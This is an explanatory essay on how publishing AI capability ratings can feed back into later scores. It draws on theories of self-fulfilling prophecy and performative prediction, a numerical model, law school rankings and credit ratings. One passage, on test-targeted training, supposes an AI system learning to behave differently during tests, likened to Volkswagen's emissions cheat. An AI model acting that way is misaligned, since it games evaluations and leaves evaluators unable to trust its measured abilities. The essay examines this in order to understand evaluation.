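# Do published ratings of AI capability inflate themselves, and would opt-in disclosure help?

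## How publishing a rating can change the thing it rates

A capability rating is a published number or rank for how capable an AI system is. Some ratings come from a single benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and others combine many tests. Evaluators run the tests and decide what to publish. A high score can bring a developer money and customers and influence what it trains for next, and any of these may raise the next version's score. When a published estimate changes behaviour that in turn changes the next estimate, the result is a reflexive loop.

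A rising benchmark score can be hard to interpret. In its technical report on GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, OpenAI disclosed that the training data had accidentally included several standard benchmarks, and Meta's Llama 2 had a similar problem, according to *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap* in Issues in Science and Technology. A model trained on a benchmark's questions may answer them well but fail on new questions of the same kind. So if a later model scores ten points higher on such a benchmark, the rise could be real gain, which also shows on fresh tasks and in use, or test-specific gain, which does not carry over to other work. It is most likely some of each, in proportions that can't be determined from the score alone.

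Publishing a score may raise the next score, but the size of that effect does not determine how much of it is score inflation, the part of a published score that exceeds real ability. A large increase would not make the score less accurate if it all came from improved ability, while a small one could be entirely inflation.

### Prophecies, prices and targets

The best-known kind of loop is the self-fulfilling prophecy, named by the sociologist Robert Merton. He defines it as a false account of a situation that sets off behaviour which makes the account true. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) illustrates this with a parable about the Last National Bank, which is sound until a rumour spreads in 1932 that it is insolvent. Depositors who believe the rumour queue up to withdraw their money, and the bank fails within two days. By contrast, predicting the return of Halley's comet does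 not affect its orbit. A footnote in the paper describes the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that makes the prediction fail.

Merton also saw that people caught in such a loop rarely notice it, because whoever made the prediction can cite what happened as proof of having been right. One way to detect the loop is to see what happens once people stop acting on the belief. White trade unionists of the time kept Black workers out of their unions on the ground that they were strikebreakers. Merton reports that this strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries whose unions had since admitted Black workers, so exclusion had been causing the strikebreaking used to justify it. The equivalent test for a rating would be to stop publishing it, or publish it to fewer people, and see whether later scores change.

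The idea has since gone by several names. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Analytical Sociology*, lists the philosopher Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect" and "Barnesian performativity" among them. Computer scientists later took up the term "performativity".

Merton's bank example only requires beliefs to change facts. The investor George Soros describes a continuing loop in which the facts also change the beliefs. His *Fallibility, reflexivity, and the human uncertainty principle* (2014) argues that people's thinking has two functions, to understand the world and to change it, and that each interferes with the other. Share prices are the standard example. In theory, a share price reflects what a company will earn, but it can also affect those earnings. A company with overpriced shares can sell new ones, and the proceeds can raise its earnings per share,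 at least for a while, so the mistaken price helps create some of the earnings that would justify it.

Another of Soros's cases resembles a capability rating more closely, because it involves numbers that everyone took for measurements. In the 1970s banks judged the creditworthiness of countries such as Brazil by ratios like debt to gross domestic product. The banks' own lending improved these ratios, and the better ratios encouraged more lending. Then the US central bank raised interest rates in 1980, and the bubble burst in 1982. Soros calls this kind of loop positive feedback, which drives beliefs and reality further apart and so cannot last. Negative feedback brings them closer together and may end in an equilibrium. Soros thinks that economists treat equilibrium as normal when it is rare, at least in financial markets.

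Goodhart's law is narrower and concerns the use of a number to control something. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975 at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference, in a discussion of money supply targets, and later called it a throwaway remark, according to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*. It holds that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A teaching dialogue from Lancaster University imagines a government that tries to slow population growth by restricting the sale of rings. Couples can marry without a ring and have children without marrying, so births continue as before and any link between ring sales and births disappears. Hennessy (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, applies the law to statistics by modelling a statistician who learns from clean data but must commit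 to a rule before the people it concerns respond.

The psychologist Donald Campbell stated a related law in the same decade. The more weight a quantitative social indicator carries in decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. Campbell drew on studies of American police who misreported crime under political pressure. Goodhart's law implies that such a crime figure stops tracking crime, and Campbell's law adds that the policing may also get worse as officers put effort into the figure.

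The contrast between Merton and Goodhart is useful for understanding AI ratings. The rumour about the Last National Bank became accurate because reality changed to match it. Ring sales became worthless as a guide to births because sales changed while births did not. A rating works like Merton's rumour when a high score attracts money that pays for a better system, and like Goodhart's statistic when a developer trains a system specifically for the test. Both can happen to the same rating in the same year.

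### Why a public forecast can still come true

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that public forecasts about people who react to them could be right only by luck, because any economic forecast with enough authority will change the activity it describes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) describe a later reply in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction will come true despite the reactions to it. Herbert Simon asked the same question that year about election polls, which can draw voters towards the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or towards the one who is behind (an underdog effect).

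The argument is short. Write ŷ for the published forecast and y for the outcome, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the response function R describe how people react, so that

y = R(ŷ).

The forecast is correct if R(ŷ) = ŷ. At a forecast of 0, the outcome cannot be lower than the forecast, so R(ŷ) − ŷ is zero or more. At a forecast of 1, the outcome cannot be higher, so the difference is zero or less. If R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, then by the intermediate value theorem the difference is zero at some forecast from 0 to 1, and that forecast comes true after publication. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for several quantities predicted at once.

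Suppose a candidate will get 45 percent of the vote plus a fifth of whatever share the last poll showed. A pollster who publishes 50 percent will be wrong, because the candidate will then get 55 percent. To be right, the pollster would have to publish 56.25 percent, since 45 plus a fifth of 56.25 is 56.25.

The pollster in this example had to know about the fifth, which is a lot to ask. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster must know how people will respond to any forecast, including how far they will believe it, and that the correct forecast depends on the degree of belief. A correct public forecast may therefore exist without anyone ever finding it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that a statistically correct public prediction can be impossible even in an otherwise well-behaved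 economy, unless the prediction draws on a very narrow class of data. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), by contrast, proves that accurate and efficient prediction of social events is always possible, however the predictions influence the data. The two results use different models and standards of accuracy, so they need not conflict.

The 1954 theorem guarantees only that a forecast and an outcome agree. If the outcome is a test score, a rating can forecast the next rating perfectly while both overstate what the system can do.

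### When repeated rating settles down

An evaluator can publish a score, wait for the reactions, test again and publish the new score, without solving for the fixed point in advance. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), the earlier paper whose title the survey borrows, gives the conditions under which this process settles down. Its example is a bank that predicts which borrowers will default. The bank charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default, and later retrains its model on the results.

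In symbols, a model with parameters θ produces a distribution of data D(θ) once the bank acts on it. Retraining picks the next model, θₜ₊₁, as the one with the lowest expected loss on the data that the current model, θₜ, brought about. A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model. Three quantities decide whether the process gets there:

- The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move when the model changes. Formally, the distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. The distance between the two distributions is the "earth mover's" distance, the least work it takes to reshape one heap of data into the other.
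- The smoothness, β, limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change.
- The strong convexity, γ, is a floor on how sharply the loss curves upwards on either side of its minimum. A sharp curve pins the best model in place.

The theorem is that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

A unit of change in the model moves the data by at most ε, and a unit of change in the data moves the best model by at most β/γ. One round of retraining therefore multiplies any gap between two models by at most εβ/γ. If that product is below 1, every round shrinks the gap, and after t rounds the distance to the stable point is at most (εβ/γ)ᵗ times the starting distance.

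Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of these conditions is missing, and they give a toy case in which no stable point exists. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is one half or more, and 1 whenever it is less. Each retraining then reverses the last prediction, so the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever. The 1954 argument assumes continuity, which rules out a jump like the one at one half. In practice, a rule that triggers heavy restrictions above some threshold score might produce such a jump.

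Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the incoming data never contradict the model, even though a different model might do better on the data it would bring about. They also distinguish two ways to predict well. A forecaster can learn, which means fitting the world as it is, or steer, which means changing the world to match the forecasts. An evaluator with a good record of predicting its own next scores could have achieved it either way.

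Such a loop doesn't require anyone to cheat. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) argues against treating performative prediction as Goodhart's law under a new name, and gives the example of a navigation app. The app recommends the fastest road, many drivers take it, and the road jams, though no driver meant to fool the app. Similarly, a rating could raise later scores without any gaming if buyers preferred the top-rated system and their payments funded improvements to it.

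### From one score to the next

A published score can affect the next score in four main ways: investment, training aimed at the test, the choice of what to publish, and deployment. These differ greatly in how much they add to the AI's ability.

The most straightforward way a rating can change an AI system is through investment. A high score helps a developer raise money, which pays for computing power, data and researchers to build a better system. The improvement is real unless the developer spends the money on passing the test. A human counterpart is the Pygmalion effect, in which high expectations lead to better performance. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) lists this effect among the documented cases where a prediction changed its own outcome, with evidence from schools, sport and workplaces.

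Training aimed at the test is harder to classify. An article in Issues in Science and Technology describes companies competing with one another by organising whole development pipelines around public tests. A system that practises thousands of programming problems probably does get better at programming, but some of this training only makes a system familiar with one set of questions or one format. The article's extreme case is Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed the car's performance while they ran, so the results described only how the car behaved during tests. An AI developer could do the same on purpose, and an AI system could also learn in training to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it.

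Selective publication, the practice of publishing good results and withholding the rest, can have a large effect on published scores without any gain in ability. If ten versions of a system are equally able, and their scores differ only by chance with a typical spread (standard deviation) of two points, the best score will be about three points above their true level on average. A developer who reports only that score will appear to have made progress. A high published score also strengthens the incentive to publish selectively again, since the next release has to beat it.

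Deployment brings in revenue, which works like investment, and a record of what customers try to do and where the system fails. A developer can use that record to fix real weaknesses. The system should then improve at customers' work, though perhaps not on the original test, so a loop that runs through deployment may add more ability than the rating measures. There is little evidence on this. The same article reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found monitoring of AI systems after release to be underdeveloped compared with testing before it. Without knowing how systems perform after release, no one can tell real gains from gains specific to the test.

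### A worked illustration

A small model shows how these pieces fit together. The numbers are an illustration, not an estimate of any actual rating. Let the loop strength, k, be the number of points by which the next score rises for each point published above a reference level r. If the next score falls instead, k is negative. Then

next score = s₀ + k × (published score − r).

Here s₀ is the score the system would get if the published score equaled the reference level r. One can think of r as the score the audience already expected and would not react to. Suppose s₀ = 60 and r = 50, and the score of 60 reflects real ability.

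With k = 0.3, an evaluator who begins by publishing 60 will find a score of 63 at the next test, because 60 is ten points above the reference level and each of those points adds 0.3. Publishing 63 leads to 63.9, then to 64.2, and the score settles at 64.3. In general the settled score is

r + (s₀ − r)/(1 − k),

which here is 50 + 10/0.7. The same expression turns up in Perdomo and colleagues, who work through a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction made about it. Without feedback the right parameter for their model is μ, and with feedback of strength ε the stable one is μ/(1 − ε). Their convergence condition carries over as well. If an evaluator judges its forecasts by squared error, the ratio γ/β equals 1, so the score settles as long as k lies between −1 and 1. At k = 1.2 the scores would run 60, 72, 86.4 and then off the top of a hundred-point scale. At k = −1 they would alternate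 between 60 and 50 for ever.

Suppose 0.1 of the loop's 0.3 is real gain and the other 0.2 is test-specific. The settled score is 14.3 points above the reference level, so the 4.3 points that the loop added to the original 60 consist of 1.4 real points (0.1 × 14.3) and 2.9 test-specific points (0.2 × 14.3). The system's ability is 61.4, and its published score is 64.3. Without the test-specific part, k would be 0.1 and the score would have settled at 61.1, all of it ability. The inflation therefore produced 0.3 of a point of real improvement, by attracting more investment than the system deserved. The overpriced shares in Soros's example work the same way.

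A negative loop pulls the score down. With k = −0.3, the sequence runs 60, 57, 57.9, 57.6 and settles at 57.7. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) uses hospital examples to distinguish self-fulfilling predictions (positive k) from self-negating ones (negative k). If a model flags a patient as likely to be readmitted, staff may arrange follow-up care that keeps the patient at home, so the prediction turns out wrong. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. In AI, k could turn negative where a high score brings trouble instead of money, for example on a test of dangerous skills. If the score then fell, it would be unclear whether the system had become less able or the developer had found reasons to score lower.

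Suppose finally that only half the audience sees the score, and that this halves k from 0.3 to 0.15. The score then settles at 61.8, so the loop adds 1.8 points instead of 4.3. The drop is more than half because each round also starts from a lower published score. If a third of the added points still reflect real gain, the test-specific part falls from 2.9 points to 1.2 and the real part from 1.4 to 0.6. In this model, restricting the audience reduces inflation but also gives up some of the real improvement that publicity would have produced.

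Treating k as constant is a simplification. It should shrink near the top of a benchmark, where scores have little room to rise, and in Soros's bubbles the feedback feeds first a boom and then the crash. The larger difficulty is measuring k. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues study almost the same equation, in which the outcome is a base value, set by a person's characteristics, plus α times the prediction. They show that if the prediction is a fixed function of those characteristics, the effects of the prediction and the characteristics cannot be separated using the data. Capable systems get high scores, and their developers would probably have gone on to build capable successors without any publicity, so a run of rising scores is weak evidence for a loop. The paper identifies conditions that make the separation possible, including randomness in the predictions, and predictions that change in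 steps while the characteristics vary smoothly. For ratings, this suggests looking for chance variation in how they were published, or comparing systems that fell just above and just below a published cut-off.

### Two meanings of opt-in disclosure

Proposals to weaken the loop by requiring consent can mean two different things. Under opt-in by the rated party, an evaluator publishes a score only if the developer agrees, and anyone can then read it. Under opt-in by the reader, the evaluator gives the score only to people or bodies that ask for it and accept terms, such as a promise not to pass it on, and the developer may have no say. Both differ from a hidden test, where the questions are secret but the scores are public. Hiding the questions makes it harder to train on them but doesn't reduce the audience for the scores.

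In the model, requiring the developer's consent changes which scores are published but doesn't change k for those scores. Systems whose developers refuse drop out of the public loop. If developers mostly refuse when the result is poor, the evaluator is cooperating in selective publication. For example, if five systems score 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, and only the developers with scores of 60 or more agree, the published average is 70, although the average for all five is 60.

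Requiring readers to opt in lowers k directly, because people who never see a score cannot react to it. If nobody sees the score, it becomes a private prediction in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense, k is zero, and the system in the illustration stays at 60. Otherwise, the effect depends on who the readers are. The calculation above assumed that half the audience accounts for half the reaction, which would be true only by coincidence. If the large investors and biggest customers sign up, most of the feedback remains even though the public sees nothing. The developer matters more than any of these readers, because if it knows its own score, it can keep training for the test whether or not anyone else sees the result.

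## Law school rankings, and the schools that withdrew

The magazine U.S. News & World Report has ranked American law schools every spring since 1990. The ranking covers all of the nearly 200 schools that the American Bar Association (ABA) accredits, and no rival has comparable influence, so its effects are easier to trace than those of most ratings.

The formula combines several measures into one score, and *Do Rankings Matter?* (Sauder and Lancaster, 2006) gives their weights for the early 2000s. Surveys of a school's reputation among legal academics, lawyers and judges made up 40 percent of the score, selectivity in admissions 25 percent, graduates' success in finding jobs 20 percent and faculty resources 15 percent.

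### How the schools responded

The standard account of what followed is *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Reactivity means that people change their behaviour because someone is measuring them. Their research included long interviews with deans, other administrators and professors. Sauder and Lancaster, who quote from the same project, count 135 interviews at more than 50 schools.

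Espeland and Sauder name two mechanisms. One is Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy, which works in several ways. Applicants treat tiny differences in rank as real, reputation survey respondents fall back on last year's rank, universities use rank to decide how much money a law school gets, and schools remake themselves to fit the criteria. The other is commensuration, which means expressing unlike qualities as amounts of a single thing. A school that trains public defenders for its own state and one that produces law professors each get a number on the same list, and readers compare the numbers.

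Schools moved money and effort towards whatever the formula counted. Deans told the interviewers that they spent far more on marketing and gave more weight to the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) when choosing students. Scholarships that had gone to students in need now went to students with high scores. Careers offices, which had mainly given advice, now worked to maximize the employment figure.

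Some schools also manipulated the figures. Sauder and Lancaster repeat a list of their tactics that the acting president of the Association of American Law Schools drew up in 2002. Schools encouraged weak candidates to apply so they could reject more people and look selective. They kept the first-year class small and took top students from other schools instead. They temporarily hired their own unemployed graduates to improve the job statistics.

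### The loop inside the formula

Sauder and Lancaster measured how applicants responded to law school rankings between 1996 and 2003. They compared each school with itself over time so that lasting advantages, such as a famous tax programme, would not distort the result. Within the top 50, a rise of one place brought a school nearly 19 more applications and raised the share of its applicants with an LSAT score of at least 160 (on a scale from 120 to 180) by 0.13 percentage points.

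Large changes in rank had visible consequences. After the University of Wisconsin fell from 23rd to 43rd in the 1997 ranking, its applications dropped by nearly 20 percent, compared with an average drop of 9 percent for the top tier. Its applicants with LSAT scores above 160 fell from 614 to 444. Most changes were much smaller and meant little, because schools in the middle had almost identical ranking scores. About two-thirds of ranked schools changed place in a typical year, often because of what Sauder and Lancaster regard as random variation. These random changes help researchers, because applicants who respond to them are responding to the rank itself.

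The same study estimated that one more percentage point of high-scoring applicants raised a school's later rank by half a place. A rise of one place therefore leads to a further rise of 0.13 × 0.5, or about 0.07 of a place. If we take that figure as the loop strength k, a school with a lasting advantage of ten places would settle at an advantage of about 10.7. This is much milder than the "vicious cycle" that one administrator described after a fall to the third tier, but the estimate counts only the effect through applicants' test scores.

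Rankings can also affect later rankings through reputation. In *Who Responds to U.S. News & World Report's Law School Rankings?*, Stake and Alexeev (2015) used data up to 2013 and found that a school's ranking score affected the next reputation survey, after allowing for the school's earlier reputation. This "echo effect", as they call it, appeared among both academics and lawyers, particularly for lower-ranked schools. An earlier study by Schmalbeck, with less data, had found no such effect.

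A complete echo would make the survey worthless as a source of information. Suppose that respondents simply repeat last year's overall score, and that the remaining 60 percent of the formula puts a school at 60. If the school starts with an overall score of 70, its next score is

0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 60 = 64.

The next scores are 61.6 and 60.6, and later ones approach 60. The survey only delays the fall for a few years. Here k is 0.4, the survey's weight in the formula. Stake and Alexeev found no factor that was a complete echo, so in this simple model the real k for the survey route would be lower.

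Echoes also make the gains from manipulation last longer. In one of Stake and Alexeev's examples, a school cuts its class size for a year, which raises its median LSAT score from 160 to 164 and moves it up the ranking. The higher rank attracts better applicants, so the school can go back to its old class size and keep part of the gain.

*The Decline & Fall of the U.S. News Rankings* (Frye and Ryan, 2025) provides evidence against a strong feedback loop. Frye and Ryan ranked schools by the test scores and grades of the students who enrolled, then compared changes in that order with changes in the U.S. News ranking a year earlier. For ranking changes between 2014 and 2021, the yearly correlations were close to zero, ranging from −0.12 to 0.09. They conclude that applicants have become largely indifferent to changes in rank.

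This does not refute the earlier estimate. An effect of 0.13 of a point per place could easily go undetected in simple correlations across all schools. A school that drops in the rankings can also use scholarships to maintain its entering students' scores. Frye and Ryan studied a later decade, when applicants had more sources of information. The effect on applicants was probably small around 2000 and may be smaller now.

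A school can rise in a ranking only by passing another school. The loop can widen gaps between schools and make an accidental order last, but it cannot raise every school's rank at once, as it could raise every AI system's score on a benchmark.

### Better schools and better numbers

Some of the response to the ranking was real improvement. One of the few deans who supported it said the numbers had made it harder for deans to "pontificate" about their programmes. Stake and Alexeev found that schools with higher ranking scores later had fewer students per teacher, though they were not sure why. If the extra teachers taught, students benefited partly because of the ranking.

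Better-qualified students are harder to classify. They make a school a better place to study, and Sauder and Lancaster treat them as a change in its actual quality. But a ranking doesn't create able applicants, so one school's gain is largely another's loss. Scholarships based on test scores have the same problem, and they may also take money away from poorer students.

The tricks with rejected applicants and temporary jobs raised schools' scores without improving the schools. Yale's law dean, Heather Gerken, wrote in *Why Yale Law School Is Leaving the U.S. News & World Report Rankings* (2022) that the school had invested in programmes that made it better but lowered its scores.

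Hiring and pay offer a partial check on this, because employers have reason to care about what graduates can do. Schools that climbed got stronger applicants and a better reputation in the survey, but Stake and Alexeev found no sign that starting salaries or employment rates responded to changes in rank. Salaries are a crude measure, since some of the most prestigious legal jobs, such as clerking for a judge, pay little at first. Still, if the feedback had mostly improved legal training, employers would probably have noticed.

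### The withdrawal of 2022

On 16 November 2022, Gerken announced that Yale, which had been first in every ranking since 1990, would stop taking part. She called the rankings "profoundly flawed" and argued that they discouraged support for public-interest careers and for students from poorer families. Test scores and grades made up a fifth of the total. She wrote that this put "tremendous pressure" on schools to overlook promising applicants who could not afford expensive test preparation (quoted in The Washington Times, 2022).

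Harvard withdrew the same day. ApplyPoint's *Yale and Harvard Law Schools Will No Longer Participate* (2022) reported that Harvard objected, among other things, to U.S. News counting low student debt in a school's favour, which could reward a school for admitting people rich enough not to borrow. Berkeley followed a day later, and then Stanford, Columbia, Georgetown, Michigan and others. Some lower-ranked schools were reluctant to join them, according to ABA Journal's *More top law schools boycott US News rankings*. Above the Law's *U.S. News Law School Rankings Preview Is Here* (2023) reported that by the following spring nearly a quarter of all law schools, including 12 of the top 14, had declined to supply internal data.

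The schools that withdrew refused to fill in the U.S. News annual questionnaire, but they could not stop the ABA from publishing the data it requires of every accredited school, including admissions figures, bar exam results and graduates' jobs ten months after graduation. In a January 2023 letter to deans, reproduced in Spivey Consulting's *Official U.S. News Statement on Law School Rankings Methodology Changes* (2023), U.S. News said it would rank every school using the public data and give more detailed profiles to schools that answered the questionnaire.

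The schools' refusal to supply data led U.S. News to drop student debt, spending per student and employment at graduation from its formula, because the ABA did not collect those figures, according to ABA Journal's *US News changes its rankings system amid boycotts*. After speaking with more than 100 deans, U.S. News also made changes they had asked for. It gave less weight to reputation and more to results, and it gave full credit for long-term, full-time fellowships that schools fund for their own graduates. Yale wanted these fellowships to count because many lead to public-service work. However, a school with enough money could also raise its employment figure by funding them, although a brief temporary job would not qualify.

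The old weights for admissions come from TaxProf Blog's *Preview of the 2023 U.S. News Law School Rankings* (2022), and the old weight for the bar exam comes from Above the Law's *Changes To U.S. News Law School Rankings Methodology Could Result In T14* (2022). The new weights below come from Above the Law's *End of an Era* (2026) and TaxProf Blog (2025).

| Part of the formula | Before the withdrawal | 2026 |
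|---|---|---|
| Reputation surveys | 40% | 25% |
| Admissions (test scores, grades, acceptance rate) | 21% | 10% |
| Bar examination results | 3% | 25% |
| Jobs and resources (formerly also debt and spending) | 36% | 40% |

Stake and Alexeev had found that a school's ranking affects its later results in the reputation surveys and the test scores and grades of its new students. U.S. News cut the two parts of the formula that contain these measures from 61 percent of the total to 35 percent, so the boycott probably weakened the feedback, though only because U.S. News chose to change the weights. Some feedback remains in the bar results, which depend partly on the students a school attracts. The change also shifted the incentive to manipulate toward bar results and jobs, which now make up 58 percent of the score, as Goodhart's law would suggest. Stake and Alexeev had argued that schools gain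 most in the long run from working on the factors without this feedback.

All the schools that withdrew were still ranked, and some rose while others fell. Stanford went from second place when the withdrawals began to sole first place in April 2026. Yale, which had been first for 36 years, sometimes in a tie, fell to joint second with Chicago. Harvard fell from joint fourth to sixth, and Columbia from joint fourth to joint ninth. Penn tied for fourth in its fourth year without sending data, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian (2026).

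It's hard to separate the effect of leaving from the effect of the new formula, but the reputation scores give a clue. In TaxProf Blog's *2026-27 U.S. News Law School Peer Reputation Rankings and Overall Rankings* (2026), Berkeley was joint fifth among academics but 16th overall, and Georgetown was joint 11th among academics but 18th overall. Other law schools still rated both highly, so their lower overall ranks came from the other parts of the formula. Above the Law's *U.S. News Law School Rankings Makes Its Smartest Methodological Change* describes the only direct penalty, which was that U.S. News ignored the reputation surveys that non-cooperating schools filled in about other schools.

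### Rating without permission

The current formula requires almost no cooperation from schools. Three-quarters of it comes from public data, and the rest from surveys of people outside the school. Derek Muller, a law professor at Notre Dame, used the public data in early 2026 to project the ranking before U.S. News released it, TaxProf Blog (2026) reported. For the 2026 edition, 157 schools confirmed or corrected their figures, according to the legal website FindLaw, and U.S. News also ranked those that didn't respond.

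The withdrawal therefore did not test opt-in by the rated party. The schools could refuse to send data and could choose which rankings to advertise, as business schools do, but U.S. News never let them veto publication. A consent rule protects the rated party only if the evaluator accepts it and no one else can compile a similar rating. The withdrawal also could not show what happens to a school when its rank disappears, because U.S. News kept ranking the schools that withdrew.

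An AI system with a public interface is in a similar position. An evaluator can pay for access, ask the system the questions and publish the score without the developer's permission. A developer that has released the model for download cannot even withdraw access from people who already have a copy.

The comparison is weaker where the developer controls access. A law school must report to the ABA to stay accredited, whereas a developer can close an evaluator's account, write terms of use that forbid publishing test results, or change the system after the test. It can also keep a model in-house, where outsiders can't test it.

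Refusing to disclose data can also hide information that evaluators need to interpret a score. The law school ranking dropped student debt and spending per student because no public source had them, and for many AI systems no public source has the training data. Outsiders could still publish a score for such a system, but they would find it harder to tell how much of the score was inflation without knowing whether the system had trained on the test questions.

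## Credit ratings, where the rated company chooses and pays the rater

U.S. News ranked law schools with or without their consent. Companies that borrow usually request and pay for their credit ratings, so these ratings show how a rating system works when it depends largely on the rated party's consent.

A credit rating is a letter grade for how likely a borrower is to repay its debts in full and on time. At Standard & Poor's (S&P) the grades run from AAA, the safest, down to D, for borrowers in default. Moody's has a similar scale from Aaa to C. Grades of BBB (Baa at Moody's) and above count as investment grade. These two agencies and Fitch have over 90 percent of the market, according to *The Economics of Solicited and Unsolicited Credit Ratings* (Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia, 2013).

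### How a company can have two accurate ratings

A downgrade can raise a company's borrowing costs in several ways. Investors may decide the company is riskier than they thought, and regulations stop some of them from holding low-rated bonds. Many loan contracts also contain rating triggers, which raise the interest rate or require collateral if the rating falls. In a 2002 Moody's survey, 87.5 percent of firms reported having such triggers. Higher borrowing costs make default more likely, which can justify the downgrade after the fact.

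Manso (2011) models this loop in *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings*. A company has a randomly varying cash flow and debt whose interest rate rises as the company's rating falls. The shareholders can default on the debt at any time, and it is in their interest to do so once the cash flow drops below a threshold. The rating agency can see the cash flow and only wants to be accurate, so it grades the company by its probability of default within a set period.

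Each side's best choice depends on the other's. If the agency becomes stricter and requires more cash flow for each grade, the company pays more interest, and its shareholders default at a higher level of cash flow. This makes default more likely at any given cash flow, so an accurate agency has to become stricter. The two are in equilibrium when neither has a reason to change. The rating is then correct given the behaviour it causes, like the self-fulfilling forecasts of Grunberg and Modigliani.

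To find the equilibria, Manso starts with the most lenient agency possible and lets the company and the agency respond to each other in turn. The default threshold rises with each round until it settles at the "soft" equilibrium, where ratings are high, debt is cheap and default is rare. If the process starts with the harshest possible agency instead, the threshold falls until it settles at the "tough" equilibrium. If both starting points lead to the same equilibrium, the company has only one accurate rating at each level of cash flow. Otherwise, the same company can have two accurate ratings at the same level of cash flow.

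Suppose a company has a 1 percent chance of defaulting within a year if it pays an A-rated borrower's interest rate, and an 8 percent chance if it pays a BB-rated borrower's. If the agency gives an A for risks below 2 percent and a BB for risks between 5 and 10 percent, either rating would be accurate once published.

The linear model in the first section had only one settled score. For a loop to have two, k must reach 1 somewhere between them, where a small change in the rating changes the next rating by the same amount. Whether this happens depends on the company. Manso finds a single equilibrium when the debt has a fixed interest rate, and under one standard model of randomly growing cash flow. But he finds three in an example where cash flow tends to return to a long-run average. Expected bankruptcy losses in that example are close to zero in the soft equilibrium and about 10 percent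 of the value of the company's assets in the tough one.

When there are several equilibria, a small shock can have a large effect. A slight rise in interest rates might eliminate the soft equilibrium. The company's rating would then fall several grades, or the company would default immediately, even though its business had hardly changed. Analysts call this a credit cliff.

The soft equilibrium is better for everyone in the model, but an agency that cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer it. Manso proposes that the company pay the agency a small fee for as long as the company survives. The agency would then choose the more lenient of two accurate ratings, and if the fee were small enough, it would still not publish an inaccurate one.

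Actual fees may be too large for that. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) found that agencies are slower to downgrade companies when a downgrade would raise their borrowing costs. This could be the sensible leniency that Manso recommends, but the effect is stronger for the agencies' most profitable clients, which suggests that the agencies are also protecting their income.

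### AIG in September 2008

The insurer American International Group (AIG) had sold credit default swaps, which work like insurance on bonds, and many of them covered securities backed by mortgages. If those securities lost value, AIG had to give its customers collateral, but often only for losses above a threshold that depended on AIG's own credit rating. Goldman Sachs's threshold, for instance, was 4 percent as long as the AIG unit that sold the swaps had a rating in the AA category, according to *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015). ThinkAdvisor's *What AIG Said About Ratings In Its Last 10-Q* (2008) reported that AIG had warned investors about these terms in August 2008.

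On 15 September, S&P lowered AIG's rating by three notches, and Moody's and Fitch each lowered it by two. McDonald and Paulson show what happened to the collateral that customers demanded on the mortgage-related swaps:

| | Friday 12 September | Monday 15 September |
|---|---|---|
| Total demanded | $23.4 billion | $32.0 billion |
| Demanded but not yet paid | $4.5 billion | $12.4 billion |

According to its 2008 annual report to regulators (*Form 10-K*), AIG estimated that the downgrades would cost it more than $20 billion in collateral and payments to end contracts. Other firms refused to lend to AIG even against collateral, and the Federal Reserve rescued it on 16 September.

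The downgrades made the crisis worse, but AIG was already in serious trouble. On the Friday before, two of its subsidiaries had failed to renew all their short-term borrowing. McDonald and Paulson put its eventual losses at more than $30 billion on the swaps and at least $21 billion on a separate business that lent out securities and invested the proceeds in mortgages. Some of the mortgage securities never paid in full. A sound company might have survived the same triggers. The investment bank Lehman Brothers also failed on 15 September, so falling markets may explain part of that day's increase. Still, AIG's near-collapse made the downgrades look right, even though they had contributed to it.

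### New grades without new facts

Companies in trouble get downgraded, but their bonds would probably fall in price even without the downgrade. To isolate the effect of the rating, researchers need ratings that change for a reason other than a change in the company's finances. This happened on 26 April 1982, when Moody's divided its broad grades into finer ones. A company rated A, for example, became A1, A2 or A3.

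Kliger and Sarig (2000), in *The Information Value of Bond Ratings*, studied how prices reacted when Moody's changed all its ratings at once, without prior announcement and without any change in the companies' risks. When a company's new grade was better than investors had expected, its debt rose in value and its shares fell, leaving the company's total value the same. Worse grades had the opposite effect. This makes sense if investors believed the new grades. Lenders gain when a company looks safer, but shareholders lose some of the advantage of keeping the profits from a risky bet while being able to walk away from the debts.

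So a rating can move prices without any new fact about the company. Investors may still have learned something, because the finer grades revealed more of what Moody's analysts already thought. But Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024), in *The Value of Ratings*, point out that by 1982 many regulations and investment rules referred to ratings, so investors may have reacted because of those rules and not because they had learned anything.

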